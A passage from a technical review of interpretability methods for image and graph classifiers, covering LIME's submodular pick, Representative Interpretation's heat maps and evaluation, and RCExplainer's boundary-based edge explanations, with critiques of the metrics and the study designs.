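These results describe the worst case, and typical cases may be much better. Iyer and Bilmes found that their algorithms performed far better than the worst-case bounds in their experiments, which did not involve neural network boundaries. One could check Representative Interpretation directly by computing the best subset exactly for a number of images and comparing its coverage with that of the greedy region. Integer programming software can often solve problems with 50 yes-or-no choices exactly. Lam and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much coverage their rule loses.

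### LIME's submodular pick

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They also wanted to give users a general view of a classifier without making them read an explanation for every input. Their procedure for this, submodular pick, chooses a few inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features.

The procedure begins by explaining every input in a collection. It then gives each feature an importance score, which is high if the feature has weight in many explanations. For text, where the features are words, the score is the square root of the feature's total weight over all the explanations. The user chooses how many explanations to select, such as ten. The procedure adds them one at a time, always choosing the explanation whose not-yet-covered features have the highest total importance.

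Suppose the budget is two explanations. The first explanation uses words with importance 5 and 3, the second shares the word with importance 5 and adds one with importance 2, and the third uses a different word with importance 4. The procedure picks the first explanation, which covers a total importance of 8. The second would add only 2, because their shared word is already covered, so the procedure picks the third and reaches 12.

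Here the greedy guarantee applies to the quantity the user wants. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) credits Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher with showing that greedy selection of a fixed number of items to maximise a monotone submodular function achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. For example, if the best ten explanations cover features with a total importance of 100, the ten chosen greedily cover features with a total importance of at least 63. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

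Representative Interpretation can't use this result to choose boundaries, because each boundary it adds reduces the number of images covered. Coverage also means something different in each method. An explanation chosen by submodular pick describes one prediction and covers a set of features, whereas a decision region covers images, and its boundaries are meant to explain all of their labels.

The 63 percent guarantee would apply, though, if we had already built many decision regions and wanted to show a user ten of them. The number of images in at least one chosen region is monotone and submodular, so a greedy choice would cover at least 63 percent as many images as the best ten regions.

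### From boundaries to heat maps

A hyperplane in feature space is hard for a person to interpret, so Lam and colleagues turn the chosen boundaries into a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that matter most. They follow Grad-CAM, a widely used method that works with the channels of the feature map. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image.

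For each chosen boundary w·t + b = 0, the procedure is as follows:

1. If x lies on the negative side, reverse the signs of w and b, so that w points towards x's side.
2. Average the entries of w over all positions in each channel. This gives one weight per channel.
3. At each position, multiply the value of each channel in x's feature map by the channel's weight and add the results. Replace negative totals with zero.
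4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale its values.

The heat map for the whole explanation is the average of the maps for the chosen boundaries.

Suppose a feature map has two channels and two positions, left and right. For one boundary, w has the entries 3 and 1 in the first channel and −2 and 0 in the second. Averaging each channel gives weights of 2 and −1. Suppose x has the values 1 and 0 in the first channel and 0.5 and 2 in the second. The weighted total on the left is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. On the right it is 0 − 2 = −2, which becomes zero, so the heat map highlights the left side of the image.

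Ordinary Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from the gradient of a class score at the image it explains. Here w is the gradient of the difference between the top two scores at a sampled reference image, which may look quite different from x. All images in a decision region lie on the same side of every chosen boundary, so they share the same channel weights. The method only has to apply these weights to another covered image's feature map to produce a heat map for that image.

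The heat map is a less exact explanation than the region it comes from. Averaging over positions discards information about where a pattern has to appear. If a channel has weights of 3 on the left and −3 on the right, the weights average to zero and the channel has no effect on the heat map, even if it determines which side of the boundary the image falls on. Replacing negative totals with zero also hides the parts of an image that count against its label.

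Averaging the maps gives every boundary equal influence, whether it excludes a thousand images or one. A redundant boundary can therefore change the heat map. In the four-candidate example, adding D to A and B would leave the covered images the same, but D's map would make up a third of the average.

### Ranking the covered images

Lam and colleagues also show the user the covered images that most resemble x. They measure resemblance with what they call semantic distance. For x and another covered image x′, it is the sum, over the chosen boundaries, of

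|w·ψ(x) − w·ψ(x′)|

where ψ(x) is the feature map of x, as before. Images with smaller distances rank higher. Each boundary's constant b would cancel in the subtraction, so each term compares how far the two images are from the boundary, in units that depend on the length of w.

Suppose the region has two boundaries, and w·ψ for x is 2 at one and 5 at the other. An image with values 3 and 4 is at a distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from x. Another image, with values 2.5 and 9, is at a distance of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so it ranks below the first.

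The measure ignores every difference that runs parallel to all the chosen boundaries. With two boundaries, it reduces a feature map of many thousands of numbers to two. Lam and colleagues intend this because they think the directions perpendicular to the boundaries capture what the covered images have in common. But two images can be far apart in feature space and still have a distance of zero by this measure, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that they look alike.

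The length of w can also affect the ranking. The printed formula doesn't show whether the method first scales each w to length one. If the method doesn't, a boundary whose w is ten times as long as another's counts ten times as much for the same separation in feature space, so one boundary could largely determine the order.

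## What tests of Representative Interpretation on images and people found

A decision region works as a general explanation only if it also applies to images that weren't used to build it. Lam and colleagues therefore built explanations from reference images and tested them on new ones. They also ran a study in which 20 people could consult the explanations while reading retinal scans.

### How the image tests worked

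The researchers trained a VGG-19 network on each of four data sets, starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 25,000 | 20 |
| Gender (photographs of people) | 2 | 47,009 | 20 |
| Retinal scans (normal and three diseases) | 4 | 108,309 | 40 |
| Food and non-food | 2 | 3,000 | 20 |

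They grouped the feature maps of the reference images into ten clusters per class with k-means, which places cluster centres so that points lie close to their nearest centre. They explained the image nearest each centre, then drew 1,000 unseen images from the test data. They gave each of these the explanation whose decision region covered it or, if no region did, the explanation from the nearest cluster.

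The tests compared Representative Interpretation with Grad-CAM, two of its successors (Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM), and ACE. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. Score-CAM uses no gradients and weights each channel by how much the network's confidence rises when the input is the image multiplied by that channel. ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts.

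None of these methods produces decision regions, so each unseen image was given the explanation from the nearest cluster. The three heat-map methods normally compute new channel weights for each image, but here they reused the weights from the cluster's central image. The results therefore measure how well their explanations transfer to other images, not how well the methods work in ordinary use.

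### Average drop and average increase

To score an explanation, Lam and colleagues kept the 20 percent of pixels that its heat map ranked highest and turned the rest black. ACE works with whole segments, so it kept slightly more. If p is the network's confidence in a class before masking and q is its confidence afterwards, the two scores are:

- average drop = the mean of max(0, p − q)/p over all images
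- average increase = the share of images for which q is greater than p

Suppose masking lowers the confidence for one dog image from 0.90 to 0.72 and raises it for another from 0.80 to 0.88. The drops are 20 percent and zero, so the average drop is 10 percent. The average increase, which is the share of images whose confidence rises, is 50 percent. A good explanation has a low average drop, because the pixels it keeps should be enough for the prediction. However, a high value is good for confidence drop, the measure for RCExplainer.

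The table gives average drop, then average increase, in percent. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

| Method | Cats and dogs | Gender | Retinal scans | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Interpretation | 2.00 / 30.72 | 12.70 / 6.12 | 12.57 / 27.54 | 8.08 / 26.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.30 / 32.90 | 23.01 / 4.40 | 35.34 / 22.02 | 9.22 / 23.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.07 / 29.12 | 29.53 / 3.46 | 21.04 / 23.24 | 9.04 / 22.14 |
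| Score-CAM | 3.72 / 28.10 | 23.88 / 3.30 | 14.12 / 25.60 | 10.44 / 19.56 |
| ACE | 36.27 / 1.36 | 46.37 / 2.26 | 65.36 / 4.44 | 39.88 / 24.80 |

Representative Interpretation had the lowest average drop on all four data sets and the highest average increase on three. Its lead was largest on the gender data, where its average drop was little more than half Grad-CAM's. On the retinal scans it beat Score-CAM by 1.55 points, barely more than the standard deviation of Score-CAM's five runs.

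No method was clearly best on the cat and dog images. Grad-CAM had the better average increase, 32.90 percent against 30.72 percent for Representative Interpretation, which had the better average drop by only 0.3 points. Average increase is also a crude measure when the network's confidence is already close to 1, since a rise from 0.9990 to 0.9995 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.9.

The experiment doesn't show that choosing boundaries well produced even the large leads, because Representative Interpretation also differs from Grad-CAM in the gradient it uses, in averaging several heat maps, and in matching unseen images to explanations by region instead of by cluster. Averaging alone could account for much of the gain, because weights computed from several images depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Two easy controls would help: Grad-CAM with its weights averaged over several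 images per cluster, and Representative Interpretation with boundaries drawn at random from the pool.

### Similar images and case studies

A second test used 1,000 random reference images as inputs and applied each explanation to the K reference images most similar to its input. With K = 1, where the only image is the input itself, Score-CAM had a slightly lower average drop than Representative Interpretation on every data set except the gender one. With larger K, Representative Interpretation did much better.

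However, the methods were not all tested on the same images. Representative Interpretation picked similar images by its semantic distance, while the others used straight-line distance in feature space. On the food data, Representative Interpretation had a worse average increase than its competitors. Lam and colleagues attribute this to the many images it picked with confidence close to 100 percent, which left little room for an increase. This selection could also improve its average drop, if images that are easy for the network to classify lose less confidence when masked.

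For a photograph of a woman in one case study, the four most similar images by semantic distance were all of adult women, and Representative Interpretation's heat maps consistently marked eyes and eyebrows. The fourth most similar image by straight-line distance was of a baby, and the other methods' heat maps marked different parts of different faces. For a non-food photograph, Representative Interpretation returned pictures that contained people and highlighted their bodies.

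The sensible appearance of these examples is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, warn that people tend to approve of heat maps that match their expectations. They imagine a network that detects tumours in X-rays by a small cross that happens to appear on every positive image. A heat map that marks the cross would be correct, but a user would probably reject it.

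### Problems with average drop

Average drop has a poor reputation as a measure, but the version Lam and colleagues used avoids its best-known flaw. Researchers usually multiply the image by the heat map, so a map that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged and causes no drop. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that highlights every pixel except the one in the top left corner. On VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 percent and an average increase of 45.51 percent, compared with 26.13 percent and 24.75 percent for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods. Lam and colleagues' fixed 20 percent mask prevents this because every heat map keeps the same number of pixels.

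Domeniconi and colleagues tested average drop more directly, again in its multiplying version. They drew circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class, so the correct heat map was the shape itself. They scored ten explanation methods on four networks and checked which measures tracked the correct answer. Average drop had the lowest correlation, both here and on FunnyBirds, another synthetic data set. A measure called ROAD did better. It ranks the pixels by importance, replaces different shares of the most and least important ones with a blend of their surroundings, and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. One of its steps replaces the least important 80 percent, so it keeps the same pixels as the mask of Lam and colleagues but avoids that mask's black areas, which are unlike anything in the training data.

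So the criticism of average drop applies only in part here. But pets and faces are usually near the middle of a photograph, so a mask that always keeps the central fifth might score well without using any explanation. Lam and colleagues did not include such a mask as a control.

The measure also ranks methods differently depending on how researchers use it. When Poppi and colleagues computed a new heat map for each image on VGG-16, Grad-CAM's average drop was 66.42 percent, far worse than Score-CAM's 26.13 percent. Grad-CAM beat Score-CAM on three of the four data sets when Lam and colleagues reused the weights on VGG-19. The two studies also used different data and masks, but the reversal is a reason not to read the table above as a general ranking.

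### Agreement and coverage

Lam and colleagues also used the decision regions as a classifier. Each image gets the label of the region that covers it or, where regions overlap, the label of the one that covers the most reference images. The results for the unseen images, in percent, are as follows.

| Data set | Agreement with the network | Coverage | Regions' accuracy on true labels | Network's accuracy on true labels |
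|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.28 | 99.84 | 98.38 | 98.80 |
| Gender | 98.98 | 98.18 | 94.95 | 94.00 |
| Retinal scans | 98.44 | 99.88 | 98.14 | 97.50 |
| Food | 98.54 | 99.68 | 97.87 | 98.50 |

Agreement is between 98.44 and 99.28 percent, and coverage on the reference images is also above 97 percent. Both stayed high on images the method had never seen.

Coverage is the share of images inside at least one of the 20 or 40 regions. It is a weak measure of how widely any single explanation applies, which was the original aim. If 20 regions together cover 99.84 percent of the images, the largest must cover at least about 5 percent, but it could cover nearly half. Lam and colleagues don't report coverage per region.

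On two data sets, the regions were more accurate than the network they explain. Lam and colleagues suggest this is because the regions don't cover some images that the network gets wrong. That could explain the gender result, where about 18 images in 1,000 lay outside every region. It can't explain the retinal result, where only about one image in 1,000 lay outside, because excluding those images could raise the network's accuracy from 97.50 to 97.62 percent at most. To reach 98.14 percent, the regions must have been right more often than the network on the 16 or so images where the two disagreed. Those disagreements are errors in explaining the network, even when the regions classified the image correctly.

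### The missing baseline

The comparison methods can't classify images, so Lam and colleagues gave no agreement figures for them. The k-means clusters already in their experiment could still be turned into a simple classifier. Each cluster would get the label that the network predicts for its central image, and each unseen image would get the label of the nearest cluster. This rule covers every image and needs no boundaries, but nobody seems to have tested it.

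The omission matters because high agreement is easy to reach when the classes are far apart in feature space. Suppose the dogs lie between 0 and 2 along some direction, the cats between 8 and 10, and the network's boundary is at 5. A hyperplane at 3 or 7 is in the wrong place, but it still agrees with the network on every image.

Training often pushes classes apart in this way. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image data sets and continued long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images. The features of each class shrank towards their mean, and the networks' predictions converged on choosing the class with the nearest mean. The researchers call this neural collapse.

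They measured it in the features that enter the last layer. Representative Interpretation uses features from two fully connected layers earlier in a standard VGG-19, where the collapse might be weaker. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, looked at earlier layers of ResNets and of BERT, a language model. The nearest-mean rule disagreed with the network more often in earlier layers, but it could still hold several layers before the end. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most intermediate layers and found that networks needed only their shallower layers to learn simple data sets. Telling cats from dogs is probably a simple task for a 19-layer network.

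The networks' accuracy on the reference images, which come from the training data, hints at where to expect collapse. It was 100 percent for cats and dogs and for food, 99.58 percent for the retinal scans and 95.34 percent for gender. The gender network was still making errors, so it had not reached the stage that Papyan and colleagues describe. Its 98.98 percent agreement is probably better evidence for the method than the 99.28 percent on cats and dogs, where a nearest-cluster rule might do just as well.

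Collapse would also weaken the idea that each region corresponds to a distinct kind of image. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into larger ones and trained networks on the merged labels. VGG-18 was an exception to the paper's main findings, since its features showed no trace of the original classes within each merged class. If VGG-19's features for dogs similarly show no trace of different kinds, ten clusters of dog images may not correspond to ten kinds of dog.

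### Lay readers and retinal scans

Lam and colleagues recruited 20 people who knew nothing about retinal disease. Each had ten minutes to read a tutorial on telling a normal retina from one with diabetic macular edema (DME). They then took two tests of 50 scans. For each scan, they could answer "definite" or "maybe" for either diagnosis, or "not sure". A correct "definite" earned two points and a correct "maybe" earned one. Wrong answers lost the same amounts, and "not sure" scored zero.

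In both tests, the subjects saw the predictions of a VGG-19 network that was 97 percent accurate, but Lam and colleagues told them it was only 80 percent accurate, to simulate distrust of a machine's diagnosis. In the second test, the subjects could also open the explanation for each scan, with its heat map and similar images, as often as they liked.

Lam and colleagues plotted the change in each person's score against how many times that person used the explanations. People who used them more improved more, and the researchers conclude that the explanations are highly effective at helping people diagnose. Lam and colleagues report no average improvement for the whole group and no significance test.

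The design can't support that conclusion. Everyone took the test without explanations first, and the second test used the same 50 scans in a new random order. Lam and colleagues argue that the shuffling made it hard to remember answers, but people can get better at reading scans just from seeing 50 of them. A control group that took the test twice without explanations would have measured this effect.

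Practice alone wouldn't explain why frequent users gained more, but motivation might. The subjects chose how often to consult the explanations, and those who consulted them most may also have spent more time on each scan. People with low first scores had more room to improve and perhaps more reason to look for help. The sample was also small, with 20 people grouped in the plot by number of actions, in bands of 30. One band is empty, and the others average five people each.

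Subjects could also score well without learning anything about retinas, by answering "definite" in line with every prediction. If the network is as accurate on these 50 scans as on the test data, this strategy has an expected score of about 94 out of 100. Even at the 80 percent accuracy that the subjects believed the network had, the expected score is 60. An explanation that merely persuades people to trust the network would therefore raise their scores. To separate trust from understanding, a study needs scans that the network gets wrong, and a network with 97 percent accuracy makes only one or two mistakes in 50.

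A better study would assign people at random to see the explanations, another method's heat maps or the predictions alone. It would use new scans in the second test and include enough of the network's mistakes to test whether the explanations help people catch them.

### Newer image models

No later paper appears to have rerun Representative Interpretation, on VGG-19 or on anything newer. Later comparisons of the rival heat-map methods suggest that results on one architecture are a poor guide to results on another. Poppi and colleagues combined average drop, how little a heat map changes when the method is applied again to the masked image, and how small the highlighted area is into a score called ADCC. Score-CAM had the best ADCC on VGG-16 and three ResNets, and Grad-CAM had the best on both ResNeXt networks.

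The measures have changed only slowly. *JAFAR* (2025) still uses average drop and average increase, alongside ADCC, to test Grad-CAM heat maps from a vision transformer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the Fake-CAM warning and relies mainly on ADCC, average increase and a measure of how far confidence falls when the highlighted parts are removed. Domeniconi and colleagues found that ADCC can also be exploited, since a heat map with the value 0.5 at almost every pixel scores about as well as real ones.

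Representative Interpretation may be hard to apply to newer networks. After its last convolution layer, a standard ResNet has only an averaging step and one fully connected layer, so this part of the network is linear and has just one boundary if there are two classes. The regions on either side of that boundary would score perfectly on coverage and agreement, but every image in a class would get the same explanation. A ResNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes could have up to 499,500 boundaries, so it would be a more demanding test than any of the four data sets used so far.

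## RCExplainer: boundaries shared by many graphs

RCExplainer finds its decision regions once, for whole classes of graphs, whereas Representative Interpretation builds a new region for every image it explains. RCExplainer then uses the regions' boundaries to train a second neural network that picks out edges. For a molecule that the classifier labels "mutagenic", this second network marks the few bonds whose removal should change the label. Bajaj and colleagues expect such explanations to be robust to noise, because boundaries that many graphs share depend little on any one graph.

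### Finding regions for a whole class

Take all the training graphs that the classifier assigns to a class c, such as "mutagenic". A set P of linear boundaries cuts the embedding space into convex polytopes, called cells below. RCExplainer counts the class-c graphs in each cell and takes the fullest cell as its decision region. Let g(P) be the number of class-c graphs in that region, and h(P) the number of graphs in it with a different predicted class. The problem is:

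maximise g(P) over all subsets P of the candidate pool, subject to h(P) ≤ δ

For each class, RCExplainer builds a pool of 50 boundaries by applying the OpenBox formula to randomly sampled training graphs. The tolerance δ is the number of other-class graphs in the fullest cell when all 50 boundaries are in place.

RCExplainer selects boundaries greedily, much as Representative Interpretation does. At each step, it adds the boundary with the lowest ratio of class-c graphs excluded to other-class graphs excluded. It adds a small constant ε to the numerator to break ties between boundaries that exclude no class-c graphs. If ε is 0.01, such a boundary scores 0.0033 if it excludes three other-class graphs and 0.005 if it excludes two, so RCExplainer picks the one that excludes three.

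A single region rarely holds a whole class, so RCExplainer covers each class with several regions, chosen one at a time. It removes the class-c graphs in the first region from its list, then looks for the region that covers the most remaining ones. It repeats this until the list is empty, then moves on to the next class. If the classifier labels 1,500 training molecules mutagenic, the first region might cover 1,100 of them, the second 300 of the remaining 400, and the third the last 100. A later region may also contain molecules that an earlier one covered, which don't count as errors because they still have the right label.

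The last regions found in this process may cover very few graphs. Boundaries shared by only five molecules are hardly common to the class, and the argument for robustness is much weaker for them. Bajaj and colleagues don't report how many regions they found or how many graphs each one covers.

### Training a network to choose edges

The explanation network processes one edge at a time. It takes the two lists of numbers that the classifier's last convolution layer produces for the edge's two nodes, and outputs a probability M that the edge belongs to the explanation. The network has two fully connected layers and 64 hidden units. The final explanation includes every edge with M above 0.5.

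Deleting an edge is a discrete step, so it provides no gradient for backpropagation. During training, RCExplainer therefore uses two weighted copies of the graph. Each edge has weight M in the kept copy and 1 − M in the remaining copy. A bond with M = 0.9 passes messages at nearly full strength in the kept copy and only weakly in the remaining copy.

Suppose the region that covers the graph has boundaries wᵢ·t + bᵢ = 0, and let Bᵢ(t) = wᵢ·t + bᵢ. The sign of Bᵢ gives the side of the boundary on which a point lies. Let t be the embedding of the original graph, t₊ that of the kept copy and t₋ that of the remaining copy. The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises from 0 to 1 as u increases. The two main loss terms are:

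- same-side loss = the average over all boundaries of σ(−Bᵢ(t) · Bᵢ(t₊))
- crossing loss = the smallest value over all boundaries of σ(Bᵢ(t) · Bᵢ(t₋))

The same-side loss is low when the kept copy is on the same side of every boundary as the original graph, which places it inside the region. The crossing loss is low when the remaining copy is on the opposite side of at least one boundary, which places it outside the region.

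Suppose a region has two boundaries, and the original graph has values of 2 and 1 at them. If the kept copy has values of 1.5 and 0.5, the products are 3 and 0.5, and the same-side loss is the average of σ(−3) and σ(−0.5), about 0.21. If the remaining copy has values of 1 and −2, the products are 2 and −2, and the crossing loss is the smaller of σ(2) and σ(−2), about 0.12. The remaining copy has crossed only the second boundary, but that is enough to take it out of the region.

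Two further terms shape the explanation. One is the sum of all the values of M, which keeps the number of selected edges small. The other is an entropy term that penalises values near 0.5, because the weighted copies resemble the real subgraphs only when most values of M are close to 0 or 1. An edge with M = 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the entropy term before averaging, and one with M = 0.95 contributes 0.20.

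The training objective multiplies its main terms, the same-side loss and the crossing loss, by λ and 1 − λ respectively. For graph classification, Bajaj and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which gives the crossing loss nine times the weight. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.9 on one synthetic data set, and 0.1 gave the best confidence drop and 0.9 the worst. For classifying single nodes, they set λ to 0.85, which favors the same-side loss, so the good results on the two kinds of task come from quite different training objectives.

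Leaving the decision region doesn't always change the label. In the cat and dog example, the dog territory isn't convex, so it takes more than one region to cover it, and an input can move from one dog region to another without changing class. A boundary in the pool may also be false, with the same class on both sides. The crossing loss rewards these moves as much as a real change of class. The tests below measure the classifier's confidence directly, so explanations that rely on such moves would lower RCExplainer's scores.

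After training, RCExplainer can explain a new graph without the boundaries. It runs the classifier's convolution layers and applies the explanation network to each edge, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of edges. A user can still look up the region that covers the graph to see which boundaries explain its label, but the explanation itself is only a set of edges.

### Confidence drop on three data sets

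Bajaj and colleagues tested graph classification on two collections of real molecules and one synthetic data set. All three have two classes.

| Data set | Graphs | Average edges | Classifier's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs (random graphs with a house-shaped or ring-shaped part) | 700 | 25.5 | 0.91 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 4,337 | 30.8 | 0.91 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 4,110 | 32.3 | 0.84 |

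The paper compares RCExplainer with five methods. GNNExplainer looks in each graph separately for the subgraph that carries the most information about the prediction. PGExplainer trains one network to do the same for many graphs. CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, also one graph at a time. SubgraphX searches through subgraphs, and PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to find the important nodes.

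RCExplainer had the largest confidence drop on all three data sets at every level of sparsity, averaged over ten runs. CF-GNNExplainer was the best of the five outside methods. As in earlier work, the comparison covered only graphs with the positive label, such as the mutagenic molecules, so it did not test explanations of "not mutagenic" classifications.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are at a disadvantage on this measure because they search for a part of the graph that supports the prediction, rather than one whose removal would overturn it. This matters when a graph contains the same evidence twice. Nitro groups (NO₂) attached to carbon rings, for example, are known to make compounds mutagenic. If a molecule has two of them, one may be enough to support the label, so removing only one may hardly lower the confidence. In the example Bajaj and colleagues show, RCExplainer marked both nitro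 groups and gave the highest weights to the bonds between their nitrogen atoms and the carbon ring, which would detach both groups if cut.

SubgraphX did much worse here than in its own published tests. Those tests set the features of the explanation's nodes to zero but left their edges in place, so messages could still pass along them. Bajaj and colleagues blocked messages on the edges. This tests removal more strictly, but it also matches how RCExplainer is trained. SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer don't rank edges, so the researchers couldn't set their sparsity exactly and compared samples with similar sparsity instead. The comparison with CF-GNNExplainer is more informative because that method and RCExplainer both try to change the prediction by removing edges.

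### Robustness to noise

To test robustness, Bajaj and colleagues added random noise to the nodes' features and inserted or deleted edges at random, altering up to 30 percent of a graph's nodes and edges. They kept only the altered graphs whose predicted class stayed the same. They then explained each of these graphs and checked whether the eight most important edges of the original explanation still ranked highly.

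Their score, AUC, is the chance that an edge from the original top eight receives a higher weight than an edge from outside it. A score of 1 means that all eight still rank above the rest, and random weights would score 0.5 on average. AUC is fairly forgiving. A molecule with 31 bonds has 8 × 23 = 184 pairs of a top-eight bond and a lower-ranked bond. If one top-eight bond falls below five of the 23 lower-ranked bonds, 179 pairs are still in the right order and the AUC is 0.97.

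RCExplainer had the best AUC on all three data sets, though PGExplainer came close on Mutagenicity. Bajaj and colleagues attribute PGExplainer's result there to structures that many of the molecules share, such as carbon rings, which its network can learn to recognise despite the noise. Graphs in the other two data sets have less in common, and PGExplainer did much worse on them. GNNExplainer was worst on most of the data. Its AUC was well below 1 even without noise, because separate runs gave different explanations for the same graph. The results were similar when the researchers used the top 4 or top 12 edges.

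A stable explanation can still be wrong. A network that ranked bonds only by which atoms they join would give very stable explanations when distant parts of a molecule changed, whatever the classifier had learned. Comparing RCExplainer with GNNExplainer also does not show that shared boundaries make RCExplainer stable. GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for every graph, whereas RCExplainer applies one fixed network to all of them, which should make it more stable even with a different loss. PGExplainer also uses one trained network, and it was generally more stable than GNNExplainer.

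### Time per explanation

On Mutagenicity, Bajaj and colleagues measured the average time to explain one unseen molecule.

| Method | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|
| RCExplainer | 0.01 |
| PGExplainer | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.2 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 4.6 |
| PGM-Explainer | 13.1 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 |

These times leave out the initial work, which for RCExplainer means extracting the regions and training the explanation network for 600 passes through the data. The paper doesn't report how long this takes. If it took an hour, RCExplainer would take less total time than SubgraphX after about 46 molecules, and less than GNNExplainer after about 3,000. The slower methods could finish sooner if only a few explanations are needed.

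### Finding planted motifs

RCExplainer can also explain the label of a single node in a large graph. Its regions then contain nodes instead of graphs, and an explanation can use only edges near the node. The classifier has three convolution layers, so the prediction depends only on the part of the graph within three steps of the node.

Bajaj and colleagues used four synthetic graphs for this task. Each consists of a random graph or a tree with small motifs attached, such as houses, rings or grids. They treated the motif's edges as the correct explanation. The table gives AUC, then accuracy. AUC here measures how well a method ranks the motif's edges above the others. A dash marks a missing figure.

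| Data set | RCExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.998 / 0.973 | – / 0.960 | – / 0.965 | 0.963 / 0.932 | 0.925 / 0.729 |
| BA-Community | 0.995 / 0.916 | – / – | – / 0.926 | 0.945 / 0.872 | 0.836 / 0.750 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.993 / 0.993 | – / 0.940 | – / 0.954 | 0.987 / 0.924 | 0.948 / 0.862 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.995 / 0.974 | – / 0.960 | – / 0.885 | 0.907 / 0.871 | 0.875 / 0.741 |

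RCExplainer scored highest in every comparison except accuracy on BA-Community, where PGM-Explainer scored 0.010 higher. RCExplainer's clearest lead was on Tree-Grid, where its AUC was 0.995, compared with 0.907 for PGExplainer.

These scores assume that the classifier uses the whole motif. A classifier might recognise a house from its roof alone, and a correct explanation would then leave out the walls and score lower. The classifiers were right on 95 to 99 percent of test nodes, so they must use features closely tied to the motifs, but they may not use every edge.

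### The variant without boundaries

RCExplainer differs from its competitors in several ways, so beating them doesn't show that the boundaries help. Bajaj and colleagues therefore built a variant called RCExp-NoLDB. It has the same explanation network and the same two terms for small and clear-cut explanations, but its main loss uses the classifier's confidence instead of the boundaries. If p₊ is the probability of the original class for the kept copy and p₋ is its probability for the remaining copy, the loss is

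−log p₊ − η / log p₋

where η is a weight. The first part is small when the kept copy alone supports the prediction. The second is small when the remaining copy no longer does, since log p₋ is then a large negative number.

RCExplainer's explanations had a significantly larger confidence drop than this variant's and were significantly more robust to noise. This is the best evidence in the paper for using boundaries. The larger drop is striking because the variant directly lowers the probability that the test measures, whereas RCExplainer only pushes the remaining copy across a boundary. Both versions train a single network on many graphs, so that can't explain the difference in robustness.

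However, the variant also changes the shape of the loss. RCExplainer's crossing loss always lies between 0 and 1, so no graph can contribute much more than another. The variant's second part has no upper limit:

| Probability p₋ | −1 / log p₋ |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |

Early in training, the remaining copy may still resemble the original graph, and p₋ can be close to 1. One graph at 0.999 then counts as much as about 100 graphs at 0.9. A few graphs on which the classifier is very confident could dominate training, and the network might learn poor explanations for the others. This alone could make the variant perform worse. Tuning η wouldn't fix this, because η scales the term equally for every graph.

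The shape of the loss could even be the only difference. The classifier's head may have been a single linear layer. If so, each of these two-class data sets had only one boundary, so there was nothing to select, and B(t) equalled the classifier's own score difference, up to sign, for every graph.

A fairer control would keep the sigmoid losses and replace Bᵢ(t) with the difference between the classifier's score for the original class and its highest other score. A second could draw boundaries at random from the pool to test the greedy selection, and a third could give each graph only the boundary computed from that graph to test whether sharing matters. If RCExplainer beat all three, the case for selecting boundaries that many graphs share would be strong. The published comparison shows only that RCExplainer's complete boundary-based loss works better than one confidence-based loss. The results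 on planted motifs don't include the variant, so they provide no evidence on this question.

### Explaining one boundary at a time

When there are more than two classes, a user may want to know why the classifier chose one class over a particular other class. For example, a chemist might ask why a classifier assigns a compound property A and not property B. RCExplainer can answer this by computing both main losses from a single boundary between the two classes instead of from all the region's boundaries.

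Bajaj and colleagues tried this on a synthetic data set with three classes. Every graph contains two motifs, and each pair of classes has one motif in common:

| Class | Motifs |
|---|---|
| c₁ | ABCD and EFGH |
| c₂ | EFGH and a third motif |
| c₃ | ABCD and the third motif |

ABCD distinguishes a c₁ graph from c₂, and EFGH distinguishes it from c₃, so neither motif alone identifies c₁. For a graph from c₁, RCExplainer marked ABCD but not EFGH when it used the boundary between c₁ and c₂, and EFGH but not ABCD when it used the boundary between c₁ and c₃. An explanation only of why the graph was classified as c₁ would have to mark one or both motifs, and it couldn't show which other class each motif rules out.

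The study consists of individual examples. Bajaj and colleagues say that graphs from the other classes behaved similarly, but they don't report how often RCExplainer found the right motif. They also refer to "the" boundary between two classes, but a head with hidden layers can have many, so the user would have to choose one. The boundary closest to the graph would be a natural choice, though a pool of sampled boundaries may not contain it.

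### A mistake in the submodularity proof

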